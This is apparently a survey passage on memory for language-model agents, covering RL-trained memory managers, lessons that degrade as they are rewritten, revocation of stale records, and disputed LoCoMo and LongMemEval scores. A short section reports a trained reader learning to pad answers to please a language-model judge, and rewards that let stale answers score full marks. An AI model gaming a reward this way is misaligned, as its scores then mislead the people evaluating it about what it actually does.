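| UPDATE to "Lives in York since June; before that, lived in Leeds and cycled to work" | York | 1 | +1 |
| DELETE the Leeds record | Unknown | 0 | −1 |
| NOOP | Leeds | 0 | −1 |

The first edit loses the bicycle and the old address, but it gets the same reward as the second. If the training data included a question about how Maya got to work in March, the rewards would differ.

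Yan and colleagues used only 152 training questions, about a tenth of the questions in LoCoMo. After training the manager, they froze its weights and trained the reader with the same reward. The reader receives 60 retrieved memories, picks out the relevant ones, then answers.

### What Memory-R1 gained

The table shows LoCoMo results for two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. F1 is the word-overlap score also used to test A-MEM, and the other columns give the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct. The "imitation" version learned by copying GPT-5's choices.

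| System | Llama, F1 | Llama, judged correct | Qwen, F1 | Qwen, judged correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zep | 22.6 | 42.8% | 23.2 | 39.0% |
| A-MEM | 29.2 | 44.8% | 26.1 | 40.8% |
| Mem0 | 30.4 | 45.7% | 30.6 | 53.3% |
| Imitation | 42.8 | 58.8% | 39.5 | 61.1% |
| Memory-R1, PPO | 41.1 | 57.5% | 41.7 | 59.5% |
| Memory-R1, GRPO | 45.0 | 62.7% | 43.1 | 61.5% |

Memory-R1 clearly beat Mem0, but so did training by imitation. Imitation also beat PPO on three of the four measures and came within half a point of GRPO on Qwen's judged score. The results are therefore better evidence for training a memory manager than for using reinforcement learning to do it.

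The models trained on LoCoMo also did better on LongMemEval without further training. With GRPO, Llama's judged score rose from 44.2% to 55.4% and Qwen's from 53.2% to 57.8%. On the 78 questions about updated facts, Llama got only one more right than before training, and Qwen got five more.

### Which edit earned the reward?

When an agent answers a question wrongly in August, the cause could be a memory edit from January, a later edit that undid it, a failed search, or a mistake by the model that answers from the retrieved memories. Identifying the cause is a credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as the history grows.

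*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) points out a flaw in using GRPO over many sessions. GRPO compares runs as if they had started from the same place, but each run has been editing its own store. Suppose one run erased the record of Maya's cycling in June and another kept it, and both then recorded her July message correctly. Only the second run can answer a question about whether she cycles to work, so GRPO would reward its July edit and penalise the same edit in the first run.

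Memory-R2 saves the store before a session and replays that session several times to compare edits made from the same starting point. It also keeps a score for the whole run. Adding the replays raised the judged score on LoCoMo from 82.8% to 87.1% and cut the share of required evidence missing from the store from 10.2% to 6.7%. Training had to begin with histories of eight sessions. When it began with 32, early mistakes spread and over 70% of the evidence ended up missing.

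The replays don't fully solve the problem for updates, because Memory-R2 assigns each question to the session that contains its evidence. If a June edit erased the fact that Maya cycles, the low score for a cycling question would count against the January session, when she mentioned her bicycle, and not against the June edit. *Uni-Mem* (2026) deals with this by tracking which later events changed a record and giving them the same score.

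Other methods give feedback sooner. *MemBuilder* (2026) generates questions about each session and asks them as soon as the manager has processed it. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) trains a separate model to score every step, using the passages known to contain the answer.

### Mem-α: a richer store and longer histories

Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, trained a model to manage three kinds of memory: a core summary of up to 512 tokens that is always in the prompt, a list of facts, and a list of dated events. Their reward has four parts:

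$$r_t = r_1 + r_{2,t} + \beta r_3 + \gamma r_{4,t}$$

Here $r_1$ is the accuracy of the final answers, $r_{2,t}$ is the share of tool calls that ran correctly at step $t$, and $r_3$ rewards a short memory. Another language model assigns $r_{4,t}$ by checking whether each edit suits the type of memory it changes. Every edit gets the same $r_1$, but $r_{2,t}$ and $r_{4,t}$ depend on the step. Without $r_{4,t}$, the average score fell from 0.642 to 0.543.

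Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 562 examples of up to 30,000 tokens. Its average score rose from 0.389 to 0.642, compared with 0.517 for GPT-4.1-mini, which used the same kind of store without this training. The trained model also worked on much longer histories, including one set of documents with 474,000 tokens, but its memory for those documents grew to 323,000 tokens, so it was keeping much of the text.

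Mem-α left conflict resolution out of both training and testing because the team considered the available tests unrealistic. It is therefore good evidence that a model can learn what to store, but little evidence about updates.

### Supersede: training on facts that change

*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tests memory updates directly. A model answers LongMemEval's 78 questions about updated facts under two conditions. In one, it reads all the relevant sessions, about two per question. In the other, it reads one session at a time and rewrites its notes, which are limited to 300 characters. It can't reread the sessions, and it answers from the notes alone.

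| Model | Reading the sessions | Using its notes | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 63% | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% | 15 |

GPT-5.4 answered 13 questions correctly only when it read the sessions, and one only from its notes. Since it could understand the updates when it read the sessions, most of the loss came from maintaining the notes.

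How much of that loss comes from updates is less clear. Many of the errors were omissions. When asked where Rachel had moved, for example, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her. Notes of 300 characters would also lose facts that never changed, and Patel doesn't report a comparison using such facts.

Patel next tested whether the notes were too short, using GPT-4.1-mini on 25 questions. Increasing the history from about two sessions to 48 cut accuracy from 68% to 28%. Raising the notes' limit to about 7,150 characters left accuracy at 28%, with four questions gained and four lost. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes this as a curve for a single system, and a searchable store with dated facts may not decline in the same way.

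Patel then trained Qwen 2.5 3B with GRPO on 2,000 generated conversations. In one, the user says "I recently settled in Chicago", and three sessions later mentions living in Atlanta now. The designed reward is:

$$r = r_{\text{cur}} + \lambda r_{\text{stale}}$$

The first term is 1 if the answer includes the current value. The second is −1 if it includes a stale value, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The reported training run used only the first term, so an answer about a changed fact could include the stale value and still earn full marks, such as one that listed both Chicago and Atlanta. The penalty can lower the score of a correct answer, such as "Atlanta; you used to live in Chicago", because the program only checks whether the old value appears in the text.

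The average reward on the generated conversations rose from 0.66 to 0.97. Training then stopped because almost every attempt succeeded, which left GRPO with no differences to learn from. On the 78 real questions, the model improved only after step 100, going from 7 correct answers at the start to 10 at step 150 and 13 at step 175. This is an encouraging sign that training on generated conversations transfers to real ones, but the gain is only six questions in one training run.

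### Better notes or better answers?

A trained system can score higher because it stores better information or because it has learned to answer in the expected style. Using exact match as the reward favours very short answers. Yan and colleagues also tried rewarding Memory-R1's reader with a language model's judgement. In one example, the reader then answered a yes-or-no question with a full explanation. Its judged score was 63.6%, up from 57.5% with the exact-match reward, but its F1 fell from 41.1 to 33.7.

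This may explain a strange result in their comparison of model sizes. These are LoCoMo scores for Qwen 2.5 before and after GRPO:

| Parameters | F1 before | F1 after | Judged correct before | Judged correct after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 24.2 | 40.5 | 41.2% | 57.9% |
| 7 billion | 29.4 | 41.3 | 58.4% | 57.5% |
| 14 billion | 36.9 | 44.4 | 50.8% | 63.5% |

The 7-billion-parameter model gained 12 F1 points without getting more answers right, at least in this comparison. The other two models improved on both measures.

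The best evidence that training improves how a model writes memories comes from experiments that use the same model to read them before and after training. Memory-R2's training raised F1 from 30.6 to 49.7 with the same untrained reader, GPT-OSS-120B. Mem-α also used a fixed reader. In Supersede, one model both writes the notes and answers from them, and training changes both skills, so the six extra answers could have come from either.

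### Facts that no question asks about

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *CMI-Mem* that a memory manager gets little or no training signal for facts outside its training questions. Some rewards also discourage keeping those facts. Mem-α rewards short memories, and Memory-R2 penalises a store that exceeds a set share of the conversation's length. If no training question is about Maya's bicycle, a manager can score better by dropping it.

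Rewards based on questions can also miss errors in what the manager writes. In another Memory-R1 example, Joanna mentions that she is allergic to turtles and cockroaches, and the trained manager adds this to an existing record of her allergies. The updated record says she is allergic to "most reptiles, including turtles and cockroaches", and repeats both animals in the next sentence. Yan and colleagues present this as a success because the manager kept information that the untrained model deleted. But cockroaches aren't reptiles, and a question about whether Joanna can have a turtle wouldn't reveal the mistake.

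CMI-Mem adds a reward that doesn't depend on a question. The reward uses embeddings to estimate how much new information from the conversation a memory adds to the store. On LongMemEval, the full system scored 68.5%, compared with 56.5% for a simpler version trained only on questions. On questions about updated facts, most of the benefit came from linking memories to their source messages. An untrained version with those links scored 65.6%, and the fully trained system scored 67.2%, a difference of about one question.

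### Does training still help with larger models?

In Supersede's results, a more capable model seems to help more than this amount of training. Under the same scoring rules and note limit, an untrained GPT-4.1-mini answered 57.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 16.7% for the trained Qwen model. Patel argues that larger models don't close the gap. None of the three tested did, but GPT-5.4 narrowed it considerably.

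Wang and colleagues compared small trained memory managers with large models that were only prompted. In their own runs, all the models used Qwen3.7-Max as the reader, but Memory-R1's LoCoMo score comes from earlier work.

| Memory manager | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory-R1, 4 billion parameters | 62.7% | 60.8% |
| CMI-Mem, 4 billion parameters | 72.1% | 67.0% |
| CMI-Mem's design, prompted Qwen3.7-Max | 72.4% | 82.5% |

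The small trained model matched the large one on LoCoMo but was 15 points behind on LongMemEval. An 8-billion-parameter version beat the prompted models on a third benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, by 56.7 to 51.3. But larger models don't always do better after training. Wang, Takanobu and colleagues found that Mem-α worked less well with an 8-billion-parameter model than with the 4-billion one.

For now, the strongest reason to train a small manager is that it can process every message more cheaply than a large model. None of these experiments trains a manager with more than 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how much a frontier model would gain from training. In July 2026, *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* called Memory-R1's approach one of the most promising in the field, but noted that the best ready-to-use memory systems didn't yet use it.

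## Lessons that get worse as they are rewritten

Agents also store lessons, or general advice drawn from past tasks, such as how to search a particular shop's website. An agent can check a stored fact, such as Maya's address, against the one message it came from. A lesson usually combines several experiences, so updating it nearly always involves consolidation, and there is no single record to check the new wording against.

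Suppose Maya's agent relies on an old delivery note and sends her parcel to the wrong address. It stores the lesson "Before posting anything to Maya, check that the address is current." A month later it sends a concert ticket to an email address she rarely uses, and merges the two experiences into "Always confirm Maya's details before ordering." The new lesson covers more cases, but it no longer includes checking that an address is current, and the agent may now ask Maya to confirm her details every time she buys an e-book.

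### How three systems update their lessons

*Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) describes a system that turns finished tasks into workflows, which are reusable sequences of steps. Each experience consists of an instruction and a record of what the agent observed and did. An "induction module" $I$ turns a set of experiences $\mathcal{E}$ into a set of workflows $\mathcal{W}$:

$$I(\mathcal{E}) \rightarrow \mathcal{W}$$

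The program adds the workflows to the text that guides the agent on later tasks. For an online shop, one workflow might be to search for the product's main features, open the best match, select the colour and size, and buy it. According to *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), the workflows come from successful attempts, and the memory grows with the variety of workflows, not the number of tasks.

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, keep a single document of strategies and code, which a language model called the curator rewrites after every question:

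$$M_{i+1} = \mathrm{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde{y}_i)$$

Here $M_i$ is the current document, $x_i$ is the question and $\tilde{y}_i$ is the model's own answer. The curator doesn't get the correct answer, so it has to judge for itself whether the method worked.

Rewriting stored lessons can work very well when one method solves every question. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. After GPT-4o stored a short program that tries every combination, its success rate rose from 10% to 99% in a version of the system that also retrieves earlier questions. Rewriting alone reached 93%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand and improved only from 12% to 14%. On 30 problems from a school mathematics competition, Claude's score rose from 23.3% to 50.0%. It scored 36.7% with the same instructions but no stored lessons, so the lessons account for about half of that gain.

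The weakness is that the curator must write out everything it keeps each time it updates the memory. Suzgun and colleagues saw it write shortcuts such as "Previous content [...] preserved" instead, so the memory used for the next question refers to lessons it no longer contains.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed ACE to avoid this (*Agentic Context Engineering*, 2025). ACE stores lessons as separate bullet points, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or harmed. The same language model plays three roles. The Generator attempts a task and notes which bullets helped or misled it, the Reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and the Curator turns those lessons into a few new bullets. Ordinary code then adds the new bullets to the list, so the model never has to rewrite the existing ones. ACE also uses embeddings to find and remove near-duplicates.

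### ACE's case against whole rewrites

Zhang, Hu and colleagues observed what they call "context collapse" when they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps, the document of lessons had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any lessons. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often a rewrite fails this badly.

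The better evidence comes from running ACE with and without itemised updates. On AppWorld's standard test tasks, ACE completed 67.3% when the model rewrote everything and 76.2% when it added separate bullets. Itemised updates therefore account for 8.9 of the 12.5 points that ACE gained over the plain agent. They are also faster: on a task of labelling financial documents, ACE took about an hour and a half for its updates and answers, compared with 18 hours for Dynamic Cheatsheet.

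Adding bullets protects the old text, but the new lessons can still be wrong. When ACE had no correct answers to learn from on the financial task, it scored 67.3%, compared with 70.7% for the model alone. With correct answers, ACE tolerated some bad lessons. It still scored 76.1% when a sabotaged Reflector supplied harmful advice at every fifth step, and it fell below the model alone only when the advice was harmful at every step.

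### Testing the rewriting itself

A lesson can be bad because the experience behind it was misleading, or because the model summarised a useful experience badly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, separated the two by giving the same records to a language model in three ways:

- **One pass:** the model reads all the records and writes the lessons once.
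- **Grouped:** the model does this separately for each type of task, and the program joins the results.
- **Streaming:** the model receives the records in small batches and updates its lessons after each one, as a working agent would.

Any difference in the results must then come from how the model consolidated the records. In several tests, the records also contained correct solutions. If an agent learned only from its own attempts, a failed attempt could teach it something false, and the error would be wrongly attributed to the rewriting step.

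In the household game ALFWorld, lessons written separately for each task type worked better than lessons written for all types together. Streaming scored 17 to 38 points lower than a single pass.

The main experiments used puzzles made of coloured grids. The model sees examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and writes a program that applies it. There are six kinds of puzzle. In one, the rule applies to the largest object, and in another, to whatever is inside a frame. GPT-5.4 first solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. It then went through the same puzzles and their correct solutions ten times, updating its lessons after each puzzle. With those lessons it solved only 10 of the 19, compared with 18 when it wrote its lessons in one pass. (The paper's abstract says that the model fails on 54%, but the figures show that it gets roughly that share right.)

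Repeating the experiment ten times gave a smaller gap, with an average of 55.8% for streaming and 70.0% for one pass. The starting score of 100% is also flattering, because the team chose puzzles that the model had just solved, and some of those successes were probably lucky. A larger test used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least half the time:

| Lessons available | Average correct | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
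| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

One round of updates barely changed the average, but the model now failed 11 of the puzzles in all ten runs. Between the first round and the tenth, the average fell by 17 points on the same puzzles, and the repeated updates are the only likely cause.

In other tests, lessons helped at first and then got worse. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent using Agent Workflow Memory succeeded in 64% of tasks with lessons from 8 examples, but in 20% with lessons from 128, the same as without memory. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tried seven published systems, including Mem0 and Letta, and each fell from its best score in at least one test. ACE lost 50 points on AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 with Claude Sonnet 5. Itemised updates may prevent a sudden collapse, but they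 didn't prevent a decline over 400 steps.

Giving the agent full control didn't prevent it either. In another experiment, agents running in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding tool, could read, revise and delete their notes however they liked. These are their scores on 50 puzzles:

| Model | No memory | Best score (step) | After 400 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% (32) | 68% |
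| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% (64) | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% (64) | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% (128) | 18% |

Each model's best score is the highest of several measurements, so it is partly luck, and GPT-5.5's gain amounted to a single puzzle. Comparing the first and last columns is more reliable. Two models finished ten points below their no-memory scores and one finished level, but Claude Sonnet 5 was still eight points above its no-memory score.

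Prompt length doesn't explain the decline, since filling the prompt with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than four points. Better instructions helped only partly. With one set of damaged lessons, an automatic prompt optimiser raised the score from 47.9% to 66.3%, using a prompt that included an instruction to treat the stored strategy "only as a tentative hint".

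### How the lessons went wrong

Some lessons failed because the model had grouped unlike cases together. In one run, after ten passes through 19 puzzles of all six kinds, GPT-5.4 had a single stored strategy, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever remained. A later puzzle required only erasing every object of one colour. Using the stored strategy, GPT-5.4 treated an object of that colour as the frame and returned an empty grid, failing all ten tests. Without memory, it passed all ten with a few lines of code.

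A lesson can also lose the condition under which it applies. Some ALFWorld tasks require the agent to examine an object under a desk lamp. After many updates, the advice for those tasks had become "always illuminate targets with the desklamp during planning and fetching". Only 8 of the 48 test tasks needed the lamp, but 21 of the 38 stored lessons opened with some version of this rule. They had displaced useful advice, such as that the agent can cool an object without first putting it in the fridge. Qwen3.5-27B, which acted on these lessons, went from completing 41 tasks to 22, compared with 19 without memory. GPT-5-nano, a small model, rewrote the lessons, so a stronger one might have kept more. In a similar run, GPT-5-nano replaced 50 lessons with a single paragraph in one update, much like the collapse that Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw.

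The third cause is overfitting, in which a lesson fits the examples too closely to work on anything else. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave a model puzzles of only one kind, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. In a separate ACE run on a mixture of household tasks, one narrow lesson was to put a mug straight in the cabinet once it was hot. That worked in the original task, but other heating tasks end at a countertop, a shelf or a side table.

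Over three passes through the examples, the file of WebShop lessons grew from 8 workflows to 16, and the new ones mostly repeated the old ones for particular products, such as shoes or electronics. One of the original workflows had the agent try the next page if it found no good match but gave no stopping point, so the agent could page through results without buying anything. The agent succeeded more often after the team deleted that workflow. The model had left most of the original workflows unchanged, so rewriting can't be the only reason lessons get worse.

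### Which part of an update does the damage

To find out, Zhang, Lin and colleagues limited what GPT-5.4 could do as it learned from 400 solved puzzles, one at a time. They then tested it on other puzzles of the same kinds. Without memory, it scored 38.6% on these puzzles.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 updates |
| --- | --- |
| Rewrite, add and delete lessons | 43.2% |
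| Add lessons only | 50.0% |
| Add and delete, but not rewrite | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| No lessons, just the solved puzzles themselves | 76.6% |

Preventing the model from rewriting lessons, while still letting it delete them, raised accuracy by 21 points. Hiding earlier lessons from a model that could only add new ones also helped a lot, probably because mistakes in old lessons influence new ones. Hiding them didn't help when the model received eight puzzles at a time, and the hidden lessons accumulated until they no longer fit in the context window.

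Updating less often also helped. When the model could rewrite freely but received 32 puzzles at once, it reached 59.0%, because it could better identify which puzzles belonged together. It still did worse than when it had the solved puzzles. Anthropic's "dreaming" likewise revises notes less often, and it draws on the session transcripts as well as the existing notes.

### Keeping the records instead

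If consolidation loses so much, an agent could keep a record of each task and skip the lessons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared the two approaches, giving the agent either all the records or a selection of them. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed:

| Test and model | No memory | All records | Best selection | ACE | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
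| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 91 | 89 | 75 | 69 | 57 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 51 | 82 | 80 | 60 | 46 | 48 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 59 | 64 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 70 | 74 | 68 | 64 |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 69 | 65 | 68 | 68 |

Records did much better than lessons on ALFWorld, where the same few types of task keep coming back. On AppWorld the gaps were smaller, and lessons sometimes did better. ACE beat every set of records with Claude Haiku 4.5, and also with Qwen when it learned from correct solutions, by 76% to 73%. On WebShop with GPT-5-mini, Agent Workflow Memory scored 59 points, compared with 53 for the full set of records and 63 for a selection of 32 records.

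The comparison favours records in one way, because "best selection" is the highest of five scores. The records also weren't completely raw. In AppWorld, for example, a language model had summarised each attempt. But none of the records merged several tasks into one lesson.

Suzgun and colleagues found the opposite with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the competition problems. The model scored 26.7% when its prompt contained every earlier question and answer, compared with 50.0% when it used the cheatsheet. Most of those earlier answers were probably wrong, since the model solved fewer than a quarter of the problems unaided. By contrast, the ALFWorld records contained only successful attempts. Records are therefore a strong alternative to lessons when the agent knows which attempts worked.

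It's less clear that agents should decide when to write a lesson. Zhang, Lin and colleagues argue that they should, because agents with that choice mostly kept records and did better in some experiments than agents forced to consolidate. But ten repeated runs on the puzzles don't show a consistent benefit. After 400 steps, agents with a choice led 49.0% to 43.2% when puzzles came one at a time, but trailed 39.8% to 47.8% with batches of eight and 55.4% to 59.0% with batches of 32.

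Keeping all the records works only until they no longer fit in the prompt. The agent then has to delete some or rely on search.

### When the records go out of date

Unlike the solution to a puzzle, many of an agent's experiences stop being a good guide when the world changes. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens then. Its agent chooses a tool for each task, and its memory records which tool has worked for that kind of task. Each run has 160 tasks in four phases of 40. The right tool stays the same in the first phase, changes a little in the second, and changes completely in the third, called the reversal. In the fourth, the old conditions return. The agent isn't told about these changes. Ordinary code makes the choices instead of a language model, so the results depend only on how each memory works.

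These are the success rates during the reversal, averaged over 50 runs:

| Memory | Success during the reversal |
| --- | --- |
| None | 30.9% |
| Keeps every record active | 21.0% |
| Replaces a record after a new success | 21.0% |
| Forgets everything after failures | 79.6% |
| TEPA | 95.0% |

Zhou and colleagues measure the harm with a "memory pollution index", the share of successes an agent loses by having a memory:

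$$\frac{S_{\text{none}} - S_{\text{memory}}}{S_{\text{none}}} = \frac{0.309 - 0.210}{0.309} \approx 0.32$$

Keeping every record reduced the agent's successes by about a third compared with having no memory. Replacing old records didn't help because the program saved only successful choices. The agent kept choosing the old tool and failing, so it rarely had a new success to save.

TEPA files each record under a key, such as the type of task and the type of input. It counts the observations that support the record, $s$, and those that conflict with it, $f$, and estimates how likely the record is to be right:

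$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

TEPA revokes the record if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the recent success rate falls below 0.34 once there are at least three outcomes. The second rule lets TEPA react quickly. After ten successes, $q$ alone wouldn't fall below 0.3 until the 25th failure. A revoked record goes into an archive that ordinary searches don't reach, and later evidence can make it active again. This is a form of invalidation, and it accounts for nearly all of TEPA's advantage. With revocation switched off, success during the reversal fell to 21.1%.

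TEPA loses about two of the 40 tasks in the reversal while it gathers evidence. In the other three phases, it also seems to do slightly worse than the memory that keeps every record active. It beat that memory by 74 points in the reversal but by only 16.7 points over all four phases, so it must have trailed by an average of about 2.4 points in the other three.

A second test involved user preferences that later feedback contradicted. During the reversal, an agent that kept every record active scored 13.8%, an agent with no memory scored 83.7%, and a version of TEPA that tries out new records before using them scored 87.2%. Over the whole test, that version did no better than the agent with no memory. Revoking records prevented the harm of keeping them all active, but the memory brought little benefit.

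The experiments also supplied TEPA with its keys. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted a fifth of them, success in the reversal fell from 95.0% to 77.7%. They didn't test keys invented by a language model, as P-Mem's are, and those could contain different mistakes. TEPA's thresholds also suit repeated outcomes better than single statements. It waits for three supporting observations before considering a new record, so Maya would have to mention York three times.

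The two studies seem to disagree about keeping every record because they test different situations. In the puzzle experiments, the records stay correct, so rewriting them can only lose information. In TEPA's reversal, the records become wrong and the agent keeps acting on them. TEPA handles this by changing which records are active, without rewriting any. This fits the puzzle results, in which deleting lessons helped and rewriting them did harm.

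Neither study covers a lesson that is only partly out of date. Suppose Maya's agent has learned from five orders that parcels arrive faster if it books a morning delivery, and then the courier that delivered two of those orders changes its timetable. The agent should check the lesson against the other three orders, but it can do that only if it kept the records of all five and noted that the lesson came from them.

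## LoCoMo and LongMemEval: two standard tests and their disputed scores

Most developers of memory systems report scores on LoCoMo, LongMemEval or both. Neither test is mainly about updates. The scores also depend so heavily on how a team runs the tests that Mem0 has scored both 39% and 94% on LongMemEval.

### LoCoMo

Maharana and colleagues published LoCoMo in 2024. Language models played pairs of people with invented personalities and life events, and human editors then fixed inconsistencies in their conversations, according to *Hippocampus* (2026). The original collection had 50 conversations, as *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) notes, but current tests use a set of ten. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Before You're Asked*, count 1,986 questions in that set, and *AMA* (2026) gives the number of each type that teams normally score:

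| Type | Questions | What the answer requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-hop | 841 | One stored fact |
| Temporal | 321 | Dates or the order of events |
| Multi-hop | 282 | Facts from several places |
| Open-domain | 96 | Outside knowledge as well |
| Unanswerable | 446 | Recognising that there is no answer; usually left out |

*Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.1% and people scored 87.9% in the original tests. Most companies now have a language model judge the answers, so their scores above 90% don't mean their systems beat people.

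LoCoMo barely tests updating because its facts hardly change. In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) found that none of its questions depend on updates or deletions, and that 94% need at most two earlier sessions. A system that kept every statement and never marked one as outdated would lose no points for it.

The answer key also has errors. In *We audited LoCoMo*, penfieldlabs found that 99 reference answers were wrong, or 6.4% of the scored questions, and that the judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. A system that answered every question correctly could therefore lose about six points, while one that gave vague answers could gain many more. As a result, small differences between scores in the nineties are close to meaningless.

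### LongMemEval

*LongMemEval* (Wu et al., 2024) uses 500 questions to test chat assistants on finding facts, combining information from different sessions, reasoning about time, handling updates and declining to answer. In the usual version, LongMemEval-S, each question comes with its own history of about 48 sessions and 115,000 tokens.

The 78 knowledge-update questions ask for the current value of something that changed. In one, the answer rises from $350,000 to $400,000, the change that P-Mem's small extractor missed. These questions test updating more directly than anything in LoCoMo, but Uddin and colleagues found that the changes involve at most two sessions, a limit Maya's two moves would reach. Because there are only 78 questions, each is worth 1.3 percentage points of the category's score.

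A system can do well on these questions without updating anything. *MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026) reports 74 of the 78 correct for a version that searches the original messages and gives the reader dated excerpts. That test did not use the company's mechanism for replacing old facts.

### The dispute between Mem0 and Zep

Mem0's 2025 paper scored Zep just below both versions of Mem0 on LoCoMo. Zep responded with a blog post, *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, claiming a clear win. According to Atlan's *Zep vs Mem0*, Zep's score was initially reported as 84%, then recalculated as 58.44%, and later given as 75.14%. Zep has since added a correction to its post acknowledging an error in the original calculation.

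The unanswerable questions probably explain the first gap, between 84% and 58.44%, which is about 394 of the 1,540 questions. Zep's score would reach 84% if the calculation counted correct answers to the 446 unanswerable questions but left those questions out of the total.

Zep still says that it outperforms Mem0 by 10%. That is a relative figure: 75.14% is 6.7 percentage points above Mem0's best score. Mem0, in turn, argued that Zep had set up Mem0's system wrongly, according to Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo*, a page from a rival project. The companies never agreed on a set-up, and their later comparisons are no closer:

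| Published by | LoCoMo: Zep | LoCoMo: Mem0 | LongMemEval: Zep | LongMemEval: Mem0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mem0, 2025 | 66.0 | 68.4 | – | – |
| Zep, 2025, corrected | 75.1 | 68.4 | – | – |
| Mem0, 2026 | 83 | 92.5 | 71.2 | 94.4 |
| Zep, 2026 | 94.7 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 90.4 |

Mem0 gives Zep a score of 71.2% on LongMemEval, which matches Zep's own 2025 result with GPT-4o, so the comparison is between an old score and a new one. Zep says its 2026 comparison used the same reader prompts and judge for both systems, but its LoCoMo figure for Mem0 is identical to one Mem0 had already published. Hebb Mind's developers couldn't reproduce that figure with Mem0's public test code. Mem0 warns in *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* that independent results "can differ by a wide margin".

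### How one test gives 52.6% and 95%

Qin and Lu report 52.6% for P-Mem on LongMemEval, and Yadav reports 95.0% for MemStrata. Both teams used all 500 questions, but little else was the same:

| | P-Mem | MemStrata |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reader | Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | Qwen 3.8 27B, reasoning on |
| Judge | Qwen3.6-35B | GPT-5.5 |
| Retrieved text per question | About 3,000 tokens | About 23,000 tokens |
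| Score with the memory system | 52.6% | 92.6%, or 95.0% with a second grading method |
| Score with the whole history | 27.0% | 92.8%, or 94.0% with the second method |

The last row uses no memory system, yet its scores are 66 points apart, so most of MemStrata's apparent lead must come from the reader and the grading.

Yadav also shows how much the grading method can change a score. The same MemStrata answers scored 78.25% on LoCoMo when the judge compared each one with the reference answer, and 90.91% when the judge first read the whole conversation and checked whether the reference was right. The second method seems fairer because the answer key contains errors, but Yadav designed it after finding problems with the grading, and no human panel has checked it.

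The gain also varied between systems. The score for answers based on stored text from Zep rose only from 59.3% to 62.5%, because the judge rejected 108 answers it had previously accepted. Yadav reviewed 30 of these and found the main point right in 27, but 25 added a detail that the conversation didn't support, such as an exact date where the speaker had said "last week".

A poor configuration can lower a score even more. Qin and Lu's baseline, MemoryOS, scored 11.2% when they filed each session under a generic label and its date, and 45.8% when they filed each session under its contents. They also measured an older release of Mem0 at 39.4% with their small reader.

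A fair comparison would use the same questions, reader, reader settings, prompt, amount of retrieved text, judge and grading rules for every system, and the same model to write the memories. The developers of each system would approve its configuration. The comparison would also include repeated runs and a run that gives the reader the whole history. When Yadav repeated identical requests, 1.5% to 2.3% of the grades changed, so a one-point lead means little.

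Yadav came close to this in a comparison with Letta. The reader received identical requests except for the retrieved text, which averaged about 23,000 tokens for each system. MemStrata answered 463 questions correctly and Letta 438. That is decent evidence for MemStrata's retrieval, although Yadav had used these questions during development.

### Do the tests still need a memory system?

In *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, Jiang and colleagues warn that a growing context window can make a memory test pointless, because the model can simply read everything. They propose measuring the difference:

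$$\Delta = \text{Score}_{\text{memory}} - \text{Score}_{\text{whole history}}$$

They rate the benchmarks by size and structure and don't measure $\Delta$, but it is easy to calculate from other teams' results. On LoCoMo, Mem0's best 2025 result gives −4.5 points. On LongMemEval, P-Mem gives +25.6 with its small reader, Zep gives +11.0 with GPT-4o, and MemStrata gives −0.2 with Qwen 3.8 27B. These are different systems, but the results suggest that a good reader now gets little extra accuracy from memory on LongMemEval. Memory can still save a lot of tokens, since MemStrata used about a fifth as many as the full history.

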